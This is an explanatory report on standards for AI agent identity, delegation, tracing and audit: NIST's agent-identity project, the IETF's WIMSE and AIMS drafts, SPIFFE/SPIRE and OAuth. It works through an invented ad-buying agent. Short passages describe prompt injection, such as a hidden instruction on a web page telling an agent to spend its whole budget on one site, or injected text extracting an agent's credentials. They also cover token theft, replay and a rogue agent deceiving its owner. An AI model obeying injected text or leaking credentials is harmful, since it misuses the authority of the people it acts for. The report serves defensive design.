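# Standards for AI agent identity, tracing, provenance and supply-chain disclosure, and the security needs they meet

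## What does an overseer need to know about an AI agent?

An AI agent is software that repeatedly consults a language model and calls tools or services until a task ends. The model chooses the next step, and ordinary programs carry it out, for example by sending an email, changing a database or paying an invoice. The people responsible for the agent, such as the employee who started it, a security team or an auditor, may later have to establish which agent acted, on whose authority, and what it did.

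Engineers have faced much the same questions about other software for decades. They have written standards for giving a running program an identity, lending it part of a person's access rights, tracing a request through many computers, listing a product's components and marking where a media file came from. Most of these standards predate AI agents, so it is unclear how much each one helps with overseeing agents.

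### The agent loop

Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, treat an agent as a workload, the usual term for a running piece of software that has a purpose and can have its own identity. Their text is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The six authors work at security and software companies, among them AWS, Okta and OpenAI. They break an agent's work into six steps:

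1. A user or another system sends the agent a request.
2. The agent gives the model the available context: the request, standing instructions, descriptions of tools and the results of earlier calls.
3. The model returns output that helps to select a tool or service.
4. The agent calls that tool or service.
5. The tool returns a result, which the agent may add to the model's context. Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the task is complete.
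6. The agent may send an answer back to the user.

Steps 1 and 6 are optional. An agent can start work without a request and finish without reporting to anyone, which is one reason records matter.

From here on, this report uses an invented example. Ana works for a company whose domain is example.com. She asks a campaign agent to make an advertising image and buy up to 2,000 euros of advertising. The campaign agent produces the image with an image-generating tool and hands the purchase to a second agent, the ad-buying sub-agent, which calls the advertising platform of a separate company. (Step 4 allows this, since a "tool" may itself be another agent.) When the platform receives an order, the request has passed through two agents and crossed from one company to another. The platform can learn about Ana only from information sent with the request or information it can look up.

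### Tools and prompt injection

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common format for connecting agents to tools, so that programmers don't have to write a separate connector for each tool. The operator of a tool runs a server that lists what the tool can do and what inputs it takes, and any agent that supports the protocol can find the tool and call it. The advertising platform, for example, might offer a "create campaign" tool. MCP relies on two older standards, OAuth and OpenID Connect, for logins and permissions (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*).

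The model receives tool descriptions and tool results as text, in the same context as Ana's instructions. This makes prompt injection possible. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* describes prompt injection as an adversary manipulating an AI system's inputs to influence its behaviour. The attacker can type an instruction to the system (direct injection) or plant it in material that the agent will read later (indirect injection).

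Suppose that a web page of advertising rates contains a hidden sentence telling agents to spend their whole budget on one obscure site. If the model's output follows that sentence, the sub-agent places the order with its genuine credentials (the data, usually signed and short-lived, with which software proves its identity) and within Ana's limit of 2,000 euros, so every identity check passes. Identity standards therefore do not prevent prompt injection, though they can limit the damage and give investigators evidence. They can also protect the credentials themselves. Kasselman and colleagues forbid giving the model any access to the agent's credentials, since injected text could otherwise induce the model to disclose them.

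### Hashes, signatures and tokens

Nearly all the standards in question use the same few pieces of cryptography.

A hash is a short string computed from a file or message. The common SHA-256 method always produces 64 hexadecimal characters, whether the input is one word or a whole language model. Changing a single character of the input produces a completely different hash, and nobody has a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash as a given one. Two people can therefore check that they hold the same file by comparing hashes, without sending the file itself.

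A valid digital signature shows that someone who controlled a particular private key signed exactly that message. The signer keeps the private key secret, but anyone may have the matching public key. Software computes the signature from the message and the private key, and anyone with the public key can check it. The signature does not show that the message is true or that the key's owner signed it, since anyone who steals the private key can also sign with it.

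Anyone checking a signature needs to know whose public key they are using. A certificate is a statement, signed by an authority they already trust, that a particular public key belongs to a particular name. If example.com runs such an authority, it can issue a certificate to the ad-buying sub-agent. The advertising platform will have little reason to rely on that certificate unless it has agreed to trust example.com's authority.

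A JSON Web Token (JWT) is a compact piece of text that carries a set of statements, called claims, and is usually signed. A token for Ana's purchase could contain her identifier, the sub-agent's identifier, the name of the advertising platform as the only permitted recipient, the permission to buy advertising, and an expiry time ten minutes away. The platform checks the signature and then reads the claims. Anyone who obtains a signed token can read its claims unless the token is also encrypted.

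Anyone who obtains an agent's credential may be able to use it. A bearer token, for example, works for any holder. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that bearer tokens often lie unprotected in configuration files and logs, as do static API keys, the long-lived strings that many services accept in place of a login. Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys an antipattern for agent identity because they identify nobody, last too long and are hard to replace.

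The remedy is proof of possession. The issuer ties the token to a public key, and the agent must show with each use that it controls the matching private key, for example by signing the request. Someone who copies the token from a log file can't use it without the private key, which was never in the log. This protects against token theft, but not against a prompt injection that causes an agent holding both the token and the key to place a bad order.

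### Eight needs

Two of the documents already named give a fair idea of what an overseer needs to know. One is a concept paper that Booth, Fisher and colleagues wrote for the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that builds and documents example systems from commercial products. They ask industry questions in six groups: general matters, identification, authentication (checking that an agent is the one it claims to be), authorization (deciding what it may do), auditing and non-repudiation (ensuring that a party cannot credibly deny an action later), and prompt injection. The paper's five areas of interest are identification, authorization, delegation of access, logging, and the tracking of data flows.

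The IETF draft is more specific about records. It describes an Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), a model of how existing identity standards fit together for agents, and is for that reason the "AIMS draft" in what follows. Kasselman and colleagues require every audit record to contain at least seven items:

1. the identifier of the agent, after authentication;
2. the user or system that delegated authority to it, if there is one;
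3. the resource or tool in question;
4. the action requested and the decision to allow or refuse it;
5. the time, and an identifier that links records of the same transaction or request;
6. the posture assessment (a check on the agent's software and surroundings) or the risk state that influenced the decision;
7. any remediation or revocation, with its cause.

For Ana's campaign, one record would list the sub-agent, Ana, the platform's ordering service, the request to spend, say, 1,900 euros, the decision to allow it, the time and the transaction number. It would also include any check of the sub-agent's software used in the decision. If example.com later cut off the sub-agent, the record would include that event and the reason.

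The seven items record the agent's permissions well but little of what it did. They include the decision on the order but not whether the order went through, and they omit the text the model received and the model's version. The draft also recommends that operators be able to reconstruct the complete chain of a task, including the resulting actions. However, this is a "SHOULD", which in IETF usage allows exceptions, whereas the seven items are a "MUST".

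Taken together, the two documents yield eight needs. The grouping is this reference's own, and neither document contains it.

| Need | What it requires | Question about Ana's agents |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | An overseer can tell which agent acted, and can tell it apart from people and from other agents. | Did the order come from Ana's ad-buying sub-agent or from a program posing as it? |
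| Authority | An overseer can tell on whose behalf the agent acted and within what limits. | Did Ana allow this sub-agent to buy advertising, and for how much? |
| Approval | A person can consent to a particular action before it happens, and can prove it later. | Did Ana confirm the 1,900-euro order? |
| Withdrawal | Someone can end an agent's access promptly, wherever the agent has it. | If Ana cancels the campaign at noon, when does the platform stop taking orders? |
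| Reconstruction | An investigator can follow the steps of a task across agents, models and tools. | Which steps led from Ana's request to this advertising site? |
| Record integrity | An investigator can detect altered or missing records. | Could someone at example.com have edited the log after the purchase? |
| Composition | An overseer can find out which models, code, tools and data make up the agent. | Which version of which model was the sub-agent using? |
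| Output origin | A recipient can find out where the agent's product came from. | Can a viewer tell that an AI system generated the advertising image? |

The two documents support some of these needs more directly than others. Identification and authority come almost directly from both. Booth and colleagues ask what metadata an agent's identity needs, whether it should last for one task or stay fixed, and how to handle action "on behalf of" someone. Approval comes from their question about binding an agent's identity to a human one when a person has to authorize a step. Withdrawal comes from their question about revoking keys and from the seventh item of the audit record.

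Findings from a May 2026 NIST workshop on incident management support the need to be able to withdraw an agent's access and reconstruct its actions. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants discussed how isolating one computer may fail to stop an agent that has access to many connected services. In that case, revoking the agent's credentials matters more than disconnecting a machine. Participants also noted that an AI system may produce different outputs under similar conditions, so investigators cannot count on reproducing an incident by running the system again and may have only the record made at the time as evidence.

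Booth and colleagues ask how agents could log their actions and intent in a "tamper-proof" manner, whereas Kasselman and colleagues require tamper-evident records, which can be changed but show traces of the change. Tamper evidence is the more realistic demand, since someone can nearly always delete a file.

There is less support for the claim that an overseer needs to know an agent's composition. The concept paper asks whether to tie an agent's identity to particular software, and the AIMS draft mentions supply-chain provenance as one signal that can influence whether an agent receives credentials, but neither requires an inventory of parts. The workshop report comes closer, stressing detailed records of deployed models, data sources, agents and third-party dependencies. The need to know an output's origin has the least direct support. Booth and colleagues want to track the provenance of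 prompts and input data so that a system can judge the risk of an action, and they want visibility into the data that agents generate. Extending this to the image that leaves Ana's company goes further than they do, but it is a natural step when the public will see what the agent produces.

The concept paper includes a group of questions on prompt injection, but the table has no row for it because the threat relates to several of the needs. Limits on authority reduce what an injected instruction can achieve, approval may catch the instruction, and reconstruction may reveal it.

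One problem in the concept paper remains awkward however the problems are grouped. Security practice calls for least privilege, which means granting only the access a task requires. Booth and colleagues ask how to do that when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions at deployment. Ana's request is in plain language, and someone or something has to turn it into a list of permissions before the agent has decided how to carry it out. The AIMS draft assumes a planning step that does this and declares the process out of scope. A standard can enforce the 2,000-euro limit exactly, whether or not that limit was well chosen.

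### What NIST has done so far

NIST proposes to adapt existing standards to agents instead of writing new ones. Besides MCP, OAuth and OpenID Connect, the concept paper lists SPIFFE, which gives running programs cryptographic identities; SCIM, which creates and removes accounts across systems; and Next Generation Access Control, a standard for detailed access rules. Kasselman and colleagues argue for the same approach because they think isolated new schemes duplicate work and produce incompatible systems.

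Booth and colleagues limit the first effort to agents inside enterprises, where an organisation can see and control both the agents and the systems they reach. They leave out external agents from untrusted sources, and so omit the advertising platform's problem in Ana's example. Example.com controls the ad-buying sub-agent as one of its own enterprise agents, but the sub-agent is an outsider to the platform, which has to decide whether to trust it before taking an order.

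Comments on the concept paper closed on 2 April 2026. Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, reports over 600 formal responses in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), a notice for a conference session on 10 November. In Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, he reports around 650 emailed responses, most with dozens of pages attached. He also says that the NCCoE decided early on to look at consumer uses as well as enterprise ones, though the concept paper had left consumer uses to possible later rounds. According to Galluzzo, respondents disagreed about whether standards should evolve or start afresh, and more of them favoured evolution.

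NIST drew on the comments for its August post, which goes through five habits that it considers dangerous:

- People give agents their own passwords and other credentials, so that nobody can tell the agent's actions from the person's.
- Developers equip agents with long-lived keys.
- Organisations grant access far broader than the task needs.
- Users run agents on their own computers under their own accounts, with everything those accounts can reach.
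- Designers rely on human approval so often that people click "allow" without reading.

None of the five is new, and NIST makes that point itself, as an argument for applying the standards that already exist.

One commenter on the post reasonably objects to stopping there, because an agent may switch tools, delegate to another agent or find a different path after receiving permission. The task can then drift from what the person intended even if every identity is known and every authorization is valid. The AIMS draft doesn't resolve this objection because it doesn't cover how to turn a request into permissions. Another commenter argues for a new architecture because an agent inherits the weaknesses of whatever organisation runs it, and these accumulate when agents from several organisations work together. That commenter's company has been developing an alternative, which is a reason for some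 caution about the argument.

On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which is separate from the identity project and contains voluntary advice for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. On 27 October, Booth and three co-authors published ten design principles for agent identity in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).

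Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises NIST's ten tenets. Each agent should have an identity distinct from the people and systems it works for, and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and humans should be involved when the stakes are higher. An agent's permissions should be kept separate from its decisions about what to try, and its actions should be recorded in a tamper-evident log that it cannot alter. These tenets correspond closely to identification, authority, approval, withdrawal and record integrity. NIST concedes that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet.

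In mid-November NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's web page, still gave the status as "Soliciting Comments". The centre has released a summary of the responses and now takes feedback on a rolling basis. The intended end product, a practice guide with worked examples from NIST's laboratories, is still to come. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that federal agencies have had to use for AI since an executive order of September 2026.)

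### How to read a standard's status

The word "standard" covers documents of very different standing, and agent identity is a field in which many of the relevant texts are unfinished.

An Internet-Draft is an IETF working document that anyone may submit. It expires within six months unless its authors renew it, and the IETF considers it inappropriate to cite one except as work in progress. Version 03 of the AIMS draft dates from July 2026 and expires on 7 January 2027. Its "MUST" is therefore a proposal by its six authors, and nobody has to comply with it.

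A draft's file name indicates who is responsible for it. The AIMS draft's name begins with "draft-klrc", from the initials of four of its authors, which marks it as a proposal by individuals. A name that begins with "draft-ietf" means that an IETF working group has adopted the text and taken charge of it, though the group may still change it heavily or abandon it.

A draft that passes review can become an RFC, a publication with a permanent number and fixed text. HTTP Message Signatures, a method for signing web requests, is RFC 9421. Some RFCs are on the standards track, while others are informational or experimental. The AIMS draft is intended to be informational, so publication would not make it an internet standard.

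Companies, foundations and consortia publish industry specifications, such as SPIFFE and MCP, under their own procedures. A specification without an RFC number can still be mature. Kasselman and colleagues describe the SPIFFE identifier as widely deployed and operationally mature, while the IETF's more general version of the same idea is still in draft.

Some projects give each part of a specification its own stability label. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for recording what software does, labels its naming conventions for generative AI "Development". Companies use these conventions, but field names may still change between versions. An auditor who searches two years of logs for a field's current name could miss every record written before the name changed.

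## How can an agent prove which program it is?

Programs have traditionally proved their identity with a password or an API key, and protecting that secret usually takes another secret. Workload identity instead relies on the platform that runs the program. An operating system records which program it started, and a cloud provider records which customer rents which machine. The issuer of a credential can check those records instead of trusting the program's own claim.

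SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an established standard for this, and SPIRE is open-source software that implements it.

### How SPIRE issues an identity

A SPIFFE identifier looks like a web address. The campaign agent's might be `spiffe://example.com/marketing/campaign-agent`. The trust domain is `example.com`, the set of systems that accept identities from one authority. The company chooses the rest. Anyone can type an identifier, so it proves nothing until a credential ties it to a cryptographic key.

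SPIRE consists of a central server for the trust domain and a small helper program on each machine. (SPIRE's developers call the helper an "agent", but it has nothing to do with AI.) Before the campaign agent can get an identity, an administrator writes a registration entry, a rule that pairs an identifier with the properties a program must have to receive it:

```
identifier:       spiffe://example.com/marketing/campaign-agent
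machine:          any machine in the "marketing" cluster
container image:  sha256:9f2c...
service account:  campaign-agent
```

The container image is the packaged program with the files it needs, identified by its hash. The service account is the account under which the cluster (a group of machines managed together) runs the program. SPIRE then issues the identity in five steps:

1. **Node attestation.** The helper proves to the server which machine it is on. On a rented machine it can forward a document signed by the cloud provider. On the company's own hardware it can use a key inside a security chip.
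2. **Workload attestation.** The campaign agent starts and asks the helper for an identity over a local connection, without a password. The helper learns from the operating system which process is asking, and from the cluster software which image and service account that process has.
3. **Matching.** SPIRE compares these properties with the registration entries for that machine. The process must have every property in an entry to receive its identifier.
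4. **Issue.** The helper creates a key pair, and the server signs a short-lived certificate that joins the public key to the identifier. The campaign agent receives the certificate, the private key and the public keys of example.com's authority, which it needs for checking other programs' certificates.
5. **Renewal.** The helper fetches a replacement before the certificate expires, commonly after an hour or less. Nobody has to restart the agent or remember a date.

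If an attacker starts a lookalike program from another image, it matches no entry and gets no credential. That protection depends on how strict the entry is. If the administrator had listed only the service account, any program running under that account could have obtained the campaign agent's credential. Kasselman and colleagues let each organisation choose which evidence to require. They accept a single piece of evidence for low-risk deployments and suggest several independent pieces for riskier ones.

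*WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents* (Ni and Liu, 2026) describes much the same arrangement for AI agents. A local proxy collects evidence from the operating system and hardware, and the identity server checks it when first issuing a credential and at each renewal.

After this process, the campaign agent can show that it is a program with the listed properties, running on a machine that example.com recognises, but its credential does not refer to Ana.

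### Which credentials can a thief use?

SPIFFE calls its credentials SVIDs (SPIFFE Verifiable Identity Documents), and they come in three formats.

| Format | What it is | Can a thief use a stolen copy? |
|---|---|---|
| X.509-SVID | A certificate, which the program presents when opening an encrypted connection | No. Opening the connection also takes the private key, which is not in the certificate. |
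| JWT-SVID | A signed token, which the program sends with a request | Yes, until it expires, at any service that the token lists as a recipient. |
| WIT-SVID | A signed token that contains the program's public key | Not alone. The recipient also demands a fresh proof, which takes the private key to make. |

A JWT-SVID is a bearer token, so its short lifetime is the main protection against theft. It suits services that can read a signed token but cannot check proof of possession. With the other two formats, a thief must steal the private key. Kasselman and colleagues recommend, but don't require, keeping that key in a security chip or another isolated store where one is available.

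### Why mutual TLS loses the caller at a proxy

TLS is the encryption behind secure web connections. Usually only the server presents a certificate. In mutual TLS both sides do, so the campaign agent and the ad-buying sub-agent would each receive the other's identifier as they connect.

In many company networks, a proxy or load balancer stands between the campaign agent and the sub-agent. The campaign agent's encrypted connection ends at the proxy, which opens a new one to the sub-agent, so the sub-agent sees the proxy's certificate instead of the campaign agent's. The proxy can pass on information about the original caller, but the sub-agent has to trust the proxy that this information is accurate. Kasselman and colleagues list gateways, service meshes and serverless platforms as other places where this happens. In such cases, they recommend putting the proof of identity in the request itself,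 so that it reaches the recipient intact.

### What the WIMSE group adds

The IETF's working group on Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (WIMSE) is writing the standards for that kind of proof. It generalises SPIFFE's model and specifies the messages that SPIFFE left to each deployment, as API Evangelist's *WIMSE* explains. Its charter covers only the identity of running software and excludes the supply chain and the identity of people.

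In the IETF's WIMSE work, a workload identifier is any address-like name that is unique within a trust domain, which includes every SPIFFE identifier. A Workload Identity Token (WIT) links that identifier to a public key. SPIFFE's version is the WIT-SVID. *WIMSE Workload Credentials* (2026) defines the token, while other documents define how a workload proves that it holds the matching private key. Two of them define proofs that are sent inside requests.

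The simpler one is Campbell and Schwenkschuster (2026), in *WIMSE Workload Proof Token*. The caller writes a second, very short-lived token and signs it with the private key. If the campaign agent sent an order to the ad-buying sub-agent, the proof could contain these claims:

```
{
  "aud": "https://ad-buyer.example.com/orders",
  "exp": 1793800860,
  "jti": "a random string, never used before",
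  "wth": "hash of the campaign agent's identity token"
}
```

The `aud` claim is the address of the request, and `exp` is the expiry time in seconds since 1970, here a minute after two in the afternoon (UTC) on 4 November 2026. On receiving the order, the sub-agent goes through these checks:

1. It validates the identity token and takes the public key from it.
2. It uses that key to check the signature on the proof.
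3. It compares `aud` with its own address, which it must know from a trusted source such as its configuration. An attacker could have forged the host name in the request.
4. It hashes the identity token and compares the result with `wth`, so that nobody can pair the proof with someone else's token.
5. It checks the expiry time and, ideally, that it has not seen the `jti` value before.

The last check is only recommended, because it is hard to do when many copies of a service share the work. An attacker who captures both tokens and can steer the request to a copy that hasn't seen them may be able to replay it before the proof expires. Campbell and Schwenkschuster therefore limit the proof's lifetime to minutes or seconds and forbid software from logging raw proofs by default.

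Campbell and Schwenkschuster describe the proof as bound to a specific request, but its claims don't cover the request's body. They cover the address, the time and the accompanying tokens. A dishonest proxy could change Ana's order from 1,900 euros to 19,000, or swap the advertising site, and the proof would still verify. Campbell and Schwenkschuster acknowledge that it offers no protection against an actively malicious intermediary.

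Signed HTTP requests close that gap. Under the WIMSE profile of HTTP Message Signatures, the caller signs the method, the path, a hash of the content and the identity token, so a proxy that altered the amount would break the signature. The service can also sign its response. At the IETF's July 2026 meeting in Vienna, Yaron Sheffer, who presented the profile, described a way to tie that response to the request it answers. When a participant asked whether an attacker could strip an optional response signature, Sheffer replied that each deployment has to decide whether to require one, according to the IETF's meeting notes.

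Both methods assume that the recipient already has the public keys of the caller's trust domain. This is easy inside example.com, but the WIMSE architecture does not cover how the separate company's advertising platform gets example.com's keys. Arndt Schwenkschuster and Yaroslav Rosomakho proposed in July that each domain publish a metadata document for this purpose. Schwenkschuster agreed that Web Bot Auth, a scheme for identifying automated visitors to websites, faces the same problem.

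All of these texts are unfinished. In June the IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)* page listed seven documents, all drafts, and in August API Evangelist found no WIMSE RFC. The table gives each text's latest status according to the July notes, the drafts and the mailing-list archive of the IETF (2026). "Last call" is the group's final round of comments before it submits a document for approval.

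| Document | What it covers | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Terms and overall model | Authors asked for last call in July; a reviewer saw inconsistencies with the credentials draft |
| Workload Identifier | The form of the name | Authors asked for last call in July |
| Workload Credentials | The certificate and the identity token | In last call in July, with comments on details |
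| Workload Proof Token | Proof of possession for one request | Version 02, August 2026; under discussion in September |
| HTTP Signatures | Signed requests and responses | In last call in early September |
| Mutual TLS | Proof of identity when connecting | Stable and close to last call in July |
| Workload Identity Practices | How platforms give workloads credentials | With the responsible IETF area director in July |

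The details are still changing. In the March version of the proof token, Campbell and Schwenkschuster gave it a separate header so that a request could also carry an ordinary OAuth bearer token. In August they moved the proof into the standard Authorization header, which can carry only one credential. They wanted this limit because a recipient that also accepted a bearer token from the caller would be only as secure as that token. The July version of the AIMS draft still uses the old header name, so software written to it would not work with software that follows the August version.

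### The AIMS draft

AIMS, the model that Kasselman and colleagues propose for agents, arranges these pieces in a stack. The layers, from the bottom up, are: identifier, credentials, provisioning (issue and renewal), authentication, authorization, and monitoring with remediation. Each layer depends on those beneath it. For example, an authorization server can't decide what the ad-buying sub-agent may do until it has confirmed that sub-agent's identity. Policy and compliance requirements apply to every layer, and Kasselman and colleagues leave each organisation to define them.

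They require every agent to have exactly one WIMSE identifier, which must stay the same for as long as the identity exists because permissions, delegation and audit records all refer to it. The agent must also hold a credential that is tied to that identifier and has an explicit expiry time. Static API keys meet neither requirement. For older services that don't accept certificates or identity tokens, an agent may exchange its main credential for one they do accept.

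The July version of the draft added a ban on giving credentials to the language model, which Sheffer had requested in a June review. *Re: Review of draft-klrc-aiagent-auth* (Bu, 2026) quotes that review and suggests keeping the keys in a separate component that receives a narrow request from the model's side and can refuse it. For example, the sub-agent's model might request a 1,900-euro order at a certain site, and the component would check the amount and the recipient before signing. Injected text could then no longer extract a key, though a bad order within the component's rules would still pass.

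Sheffer supported the draft, but the most serious of his several other complaints was that it never explains when an agent needs WIMSE, when it needs OAuth (the standard for granting a program limited access), and when it needs both. He would use WIMSE alone for calls inside one trust domain without delegation, and add OAuth when a request must show whom the agent is acting for. In July, Brian Campbell, who co-wrote both the AIMS draft and the proof token, suggested a slightly different rule, with OAuth at the boundary of the trust domain and WIMSE within it. The August change to the proof token makes a clear answer more urgent, because developers can no longer send both kinds of token in the way they might have expected.

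Sheffer also wanted a provision for removing credentials when an agent retires, and a rule on how long its identifier stays on file so that investigators can still look it up. The July version still describes only first issue and renewal, so an auditor who finds a retired sub-agent's identifier in a two-year-old log may have nowhere to look it up.

By 9 September 2026 the WIMSE group had adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, and the IETF now lists draft-ietf-wimse-aims as its replacement. The rules described here come from the July version, and the group may still change them.

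### Are agents workloads?

The whole approach depends on treating an agent as a workload. Jeff Lombardo, one of the six authors, argues for this at length. His *Assembly Required* says the industry already has the standards but lacks an "assembly" of them. He thinks an agent needs an identifier, credentials and permissions, as other services do. He considers it a riskier workload because it chooses its tools while running, often crosses company boundaries within a single task, may exist for only seconds, and is a valuable target if its credentials are loose.

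Not everyone in the group agreed. The IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026) records that at an interim meeting in June, Justin Richer, who co-chairs the group but was speaking for himself, asked what it looks like "when your agent looks like a workload". He wanted the draft to cover only the cases it works for. In July one participant asked whether the authors could separate the two terms. Another opposed adoption at that stage because the draft conflated definitions. A third doubted that all agents are workloads and asked whether something with only a client ID and a secret (in effect a username and password for software) counts as one.

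The replies dealt with the definition only in part. Rosomakho, presenting, said that the authors were not proposing anything new and that any missing pieces would be formalised elsewhere. Schwenkschuster supported adoption but wanted crisp definitions. Several others backed the work, among them Nick Steele of OpenAI, who is one of the authors. (Kasselman, the lead author, also co-chairs the group, and in June he described himself as conflicted about when to call for adoption.)

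The claim seems right as a matter of definition, since every agent runs on some computer as some program. The client-ID question is harder to dismiss because it is about evidence. SPIRE can verify the campaign agent's identity because example.com controls the machine, the image and the service account. If example.com rented the ad-buying sub-agent from a vendor, it would control none of these and might have only a client ID and a secret as evidence. Sheffer, who also raised this case, considers the model a good fit for software that a company builds and runs itself, but a much weaker fit for agents bought or rented from others.

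Ni and Liu propose a partial remedy for dealings between companies, a "dual-identity" credential that contains the identifiers and public keys of both the agent and its owner. The owner may be a person, a device or an automated policy system. The owner can sign the agent's request before it goes to the identity server, act as a gateway for all requests, or answer a challenge from the server. The advertising platform would then see that example.com had approved the sub-agent. The credential would not reveal what software the vendor was running. Ni and Liu also warn that a rogue agent might trick its owner into signing.

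### What can change under one identifier

A constant identifier is useful for permissions and logs, but much of an agent's behaviour can change without changing the identifier. The registration entry for the campaign agent lists the hash of a container image, which holds the program that runs the loop. The language model often runs on another company's servers, and the agent may load its standing instructions, memory and list of tools from a database when it starts. Someone could replace all four without changing the image. The helper would find the same hash and renew the same identity, and the ad-buying sub-agent would have no sign that its caller now worked differently.

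Ordinary software has this problem too, since a configuration file can change what a program does, but it matters more with agents because one sentence in the instructions can redirect the whole task. An administrator could make a hash of the instructions and the model's version a condition of the credential, though every change of wording would then require a new registration entry. The checks Kasselman and colleagues describe may include software measurements and configuration, but no particular check is required. Sheffer suggested that an agent might also send fresh evidence with individual messages, which would catch changes between renewals.

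Proxies cause the same problem for proof about the platform as they do for mutual TLS. In July, Tirumal Reddy and Nathanael Ritz presented a draft that would carry this evidence in HTTP headers instead. One participant thought the draft had a critical security flaw, and another considered the combination of platform and key evidence very complex.

The identifier can also be too coarse. If example.com runs five copies of the campaign agent, all five match the same entry and receive the same SPIFFE identifier. The log then shows that a campaign agent placed an order, but not which copy did. The WIMSE architecture draft now distinguishes a workload from a workload instance. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) goes further for platforms that host many agent instances per customer, and gives each agent an identifier that the platform never reassigns. Carleton works at Anthropic.

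### Sub-agents that share a credential

Suppose the campaign agent starts the ad-buying sub-agent inside its own process. The sub-agent inherits the parent's credentials, so every request appears to the advertising platform to come from the campaign agent. Karthik Rampalli described this situation to the WIMSE group in July and proposed PEDIGREE, a record of delegation at each hop that would supplement workload credentials. He added that a compromised parent can affect the whole chain.

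Two participants questioned the premise. One asked how agents could share a credential if each use requires proof of possession. The other pointed out that OAuth already has ways to prevent sharing.

Proof of possession can distinguish a sub-agent from its parent when the sub-agent runs as a separate program, because the private key stays with the parent unless someone copies it. Within a single process, both agents can use the same key and produce equally valid proofs. SPIRE can't tell them apart either, because they run as one operating-system process. The AIMS rule of one identifier per agent would rule out this arrangement, but the cryptography doesn't enforce that rule. To separate the two identities, Example.com has to run the sub-agent as its own workload with its own registration entry, which adds work whenever agents start other agents for a few seconds at a time. Even then, the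 two identities alone would not show that the campaign agent had handed the task to the sub-agent.

### How much of this is in use?

Evidence of adoption is limited. Lombardo's best example is workload identity federation, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake now support. It lets customers' programs sign in with short-lived credentials from the customer's own platform instead of an API key. He gives no figures for how many customers use it, and as an author of AIMS he has a stake in its adoption. Richer observed in July that the three companies' implementations differ, so code written for one may not work with another.

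API Evangelist, which catalogues APIs (the interfaces that services offer to other software), scanned its catalogue in August 2026 and found thirteen providers whose published API descriptions declare mutual TLS. Calculating a percentage would require the size of the catalogue, and a provider may support mutual TLS without declaring it. The scan is also weak evidence of use inside company networks, where most workload identity operates. Still, it suggests that few public services are ready to recognise an outside agent by its certificate.

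According to the blog IAMDevBox, an analysis of more than 5,200 open-source MCP servers found that 53% relied on static API keys and 8.5% used OAuth. These figures are second-hand and cover published code, some of which may have hardly any users, so they are weak evidence about what large companies run. There is at least demand for something better. At the June meeting, Paul Carleton said every conversation with enterprises about MCP eventually turns to how an agent should authenticate.

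## How can a service tell on whose behalf an agent acts?

A workload credential can show the advertising platform that an order came from example.com's ad-buying sub-agent, but not that Ana asked for the purchase. Services mostly use OAuth for that. OAuth is the framework behind the web page where someone can let an app read their calendar. The person approves limited access, and the app receives an access token instead of the person's password.

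### How Ana authorizes the campaign agent

OAuth has four roles. Ana is the resource owner, the person whose access would be shared. The campaign agent is the client, the program that requests some of that access. The authorization server, which example.com runs, checks who Ana is, asks for her approval and issues tokens. The resource server is the service that accepts the tokens. A program's role can change from call to call. For example, the ad-buying sub-agent is a resource server when the campaign agent calls it, and a client when it calls another service.

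When a person delegates to an agent, Kasselman and colleagues recommend OAuth's authorization-code flow:

1. The campaign agent generates a random secret. It opens Ana's browser at the authorization server and sends along a hash of the secret, the service it wants to call and the permissions it wants.
2. Ana logs in, preferably with a passkey or another method that resists phishing, and approves the request. The agent never sees her password.
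3. The authorization server sends the browser back to the agent with a short-lived code.
4. The agent sends the code and the original secret directly to the authorization server. It also proves its own identity, for which Kasselman and colleagues want it to use its workload credential and not a long-lived client secret.
5. The server hashes the secret, compares the result with the hash from step 1 and returns an access token.

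The flow uses a random secret because the code travels through the browser, where another program might intercept it. Only the program that started the flow has the secret, so no other program can redeem the code. This safeguard is called PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange).

If the access token is a JWT, its claims could look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "sub": "ana@example.com",
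  "client_id": "spiffe://example.com/marketing/campaign-agent",
  "aud": "https://ad-buyer.example.com",
  "scope": "ads:buy",
  "exp": 1793801400
}
```

The issuer (`iss`) is example.com's authorization server. The subject (`sub`) is Ana, and `client_id` identifies the agent acting for her. Only the audience (`aud`), here the ad-buying sub-agent, should accept the token. The scope lists the permissions, and the token expires at 14:10 UTC on 4 November 2026.

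Some authorization servers issue tokens that look like random text to everyone else. The resource server then has to send the token to the authorization server and ask what it stands for, which OAuth calls introspection. This requires an extra call but keeps Ana's details out of the token.

### Exchanging one token for another

Suppose the sub-agent must reserve the money with example.com's budget service before it places an order. It holds the token above, but the budget service should reject that token because its audience is the sub-agent. The sub-agent needs a new token that the budget service will accept and that is still about Ana.

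Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define how to get one. Their text is RFC 8693, a Proposed Standard on the IETF's standards track, which makes it more settled than most documents in this field. The sub-agent sends the authorization server a request with these parameters:

```
grant_type:          urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
subject_token:       the token received from the campaign agent
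subject_token_type:  urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
actor_token:         the sub-agent's own identity token
actor_token_type:    urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:jwt
resource:            https://budget.example.com
scope:               budget:reserve
```

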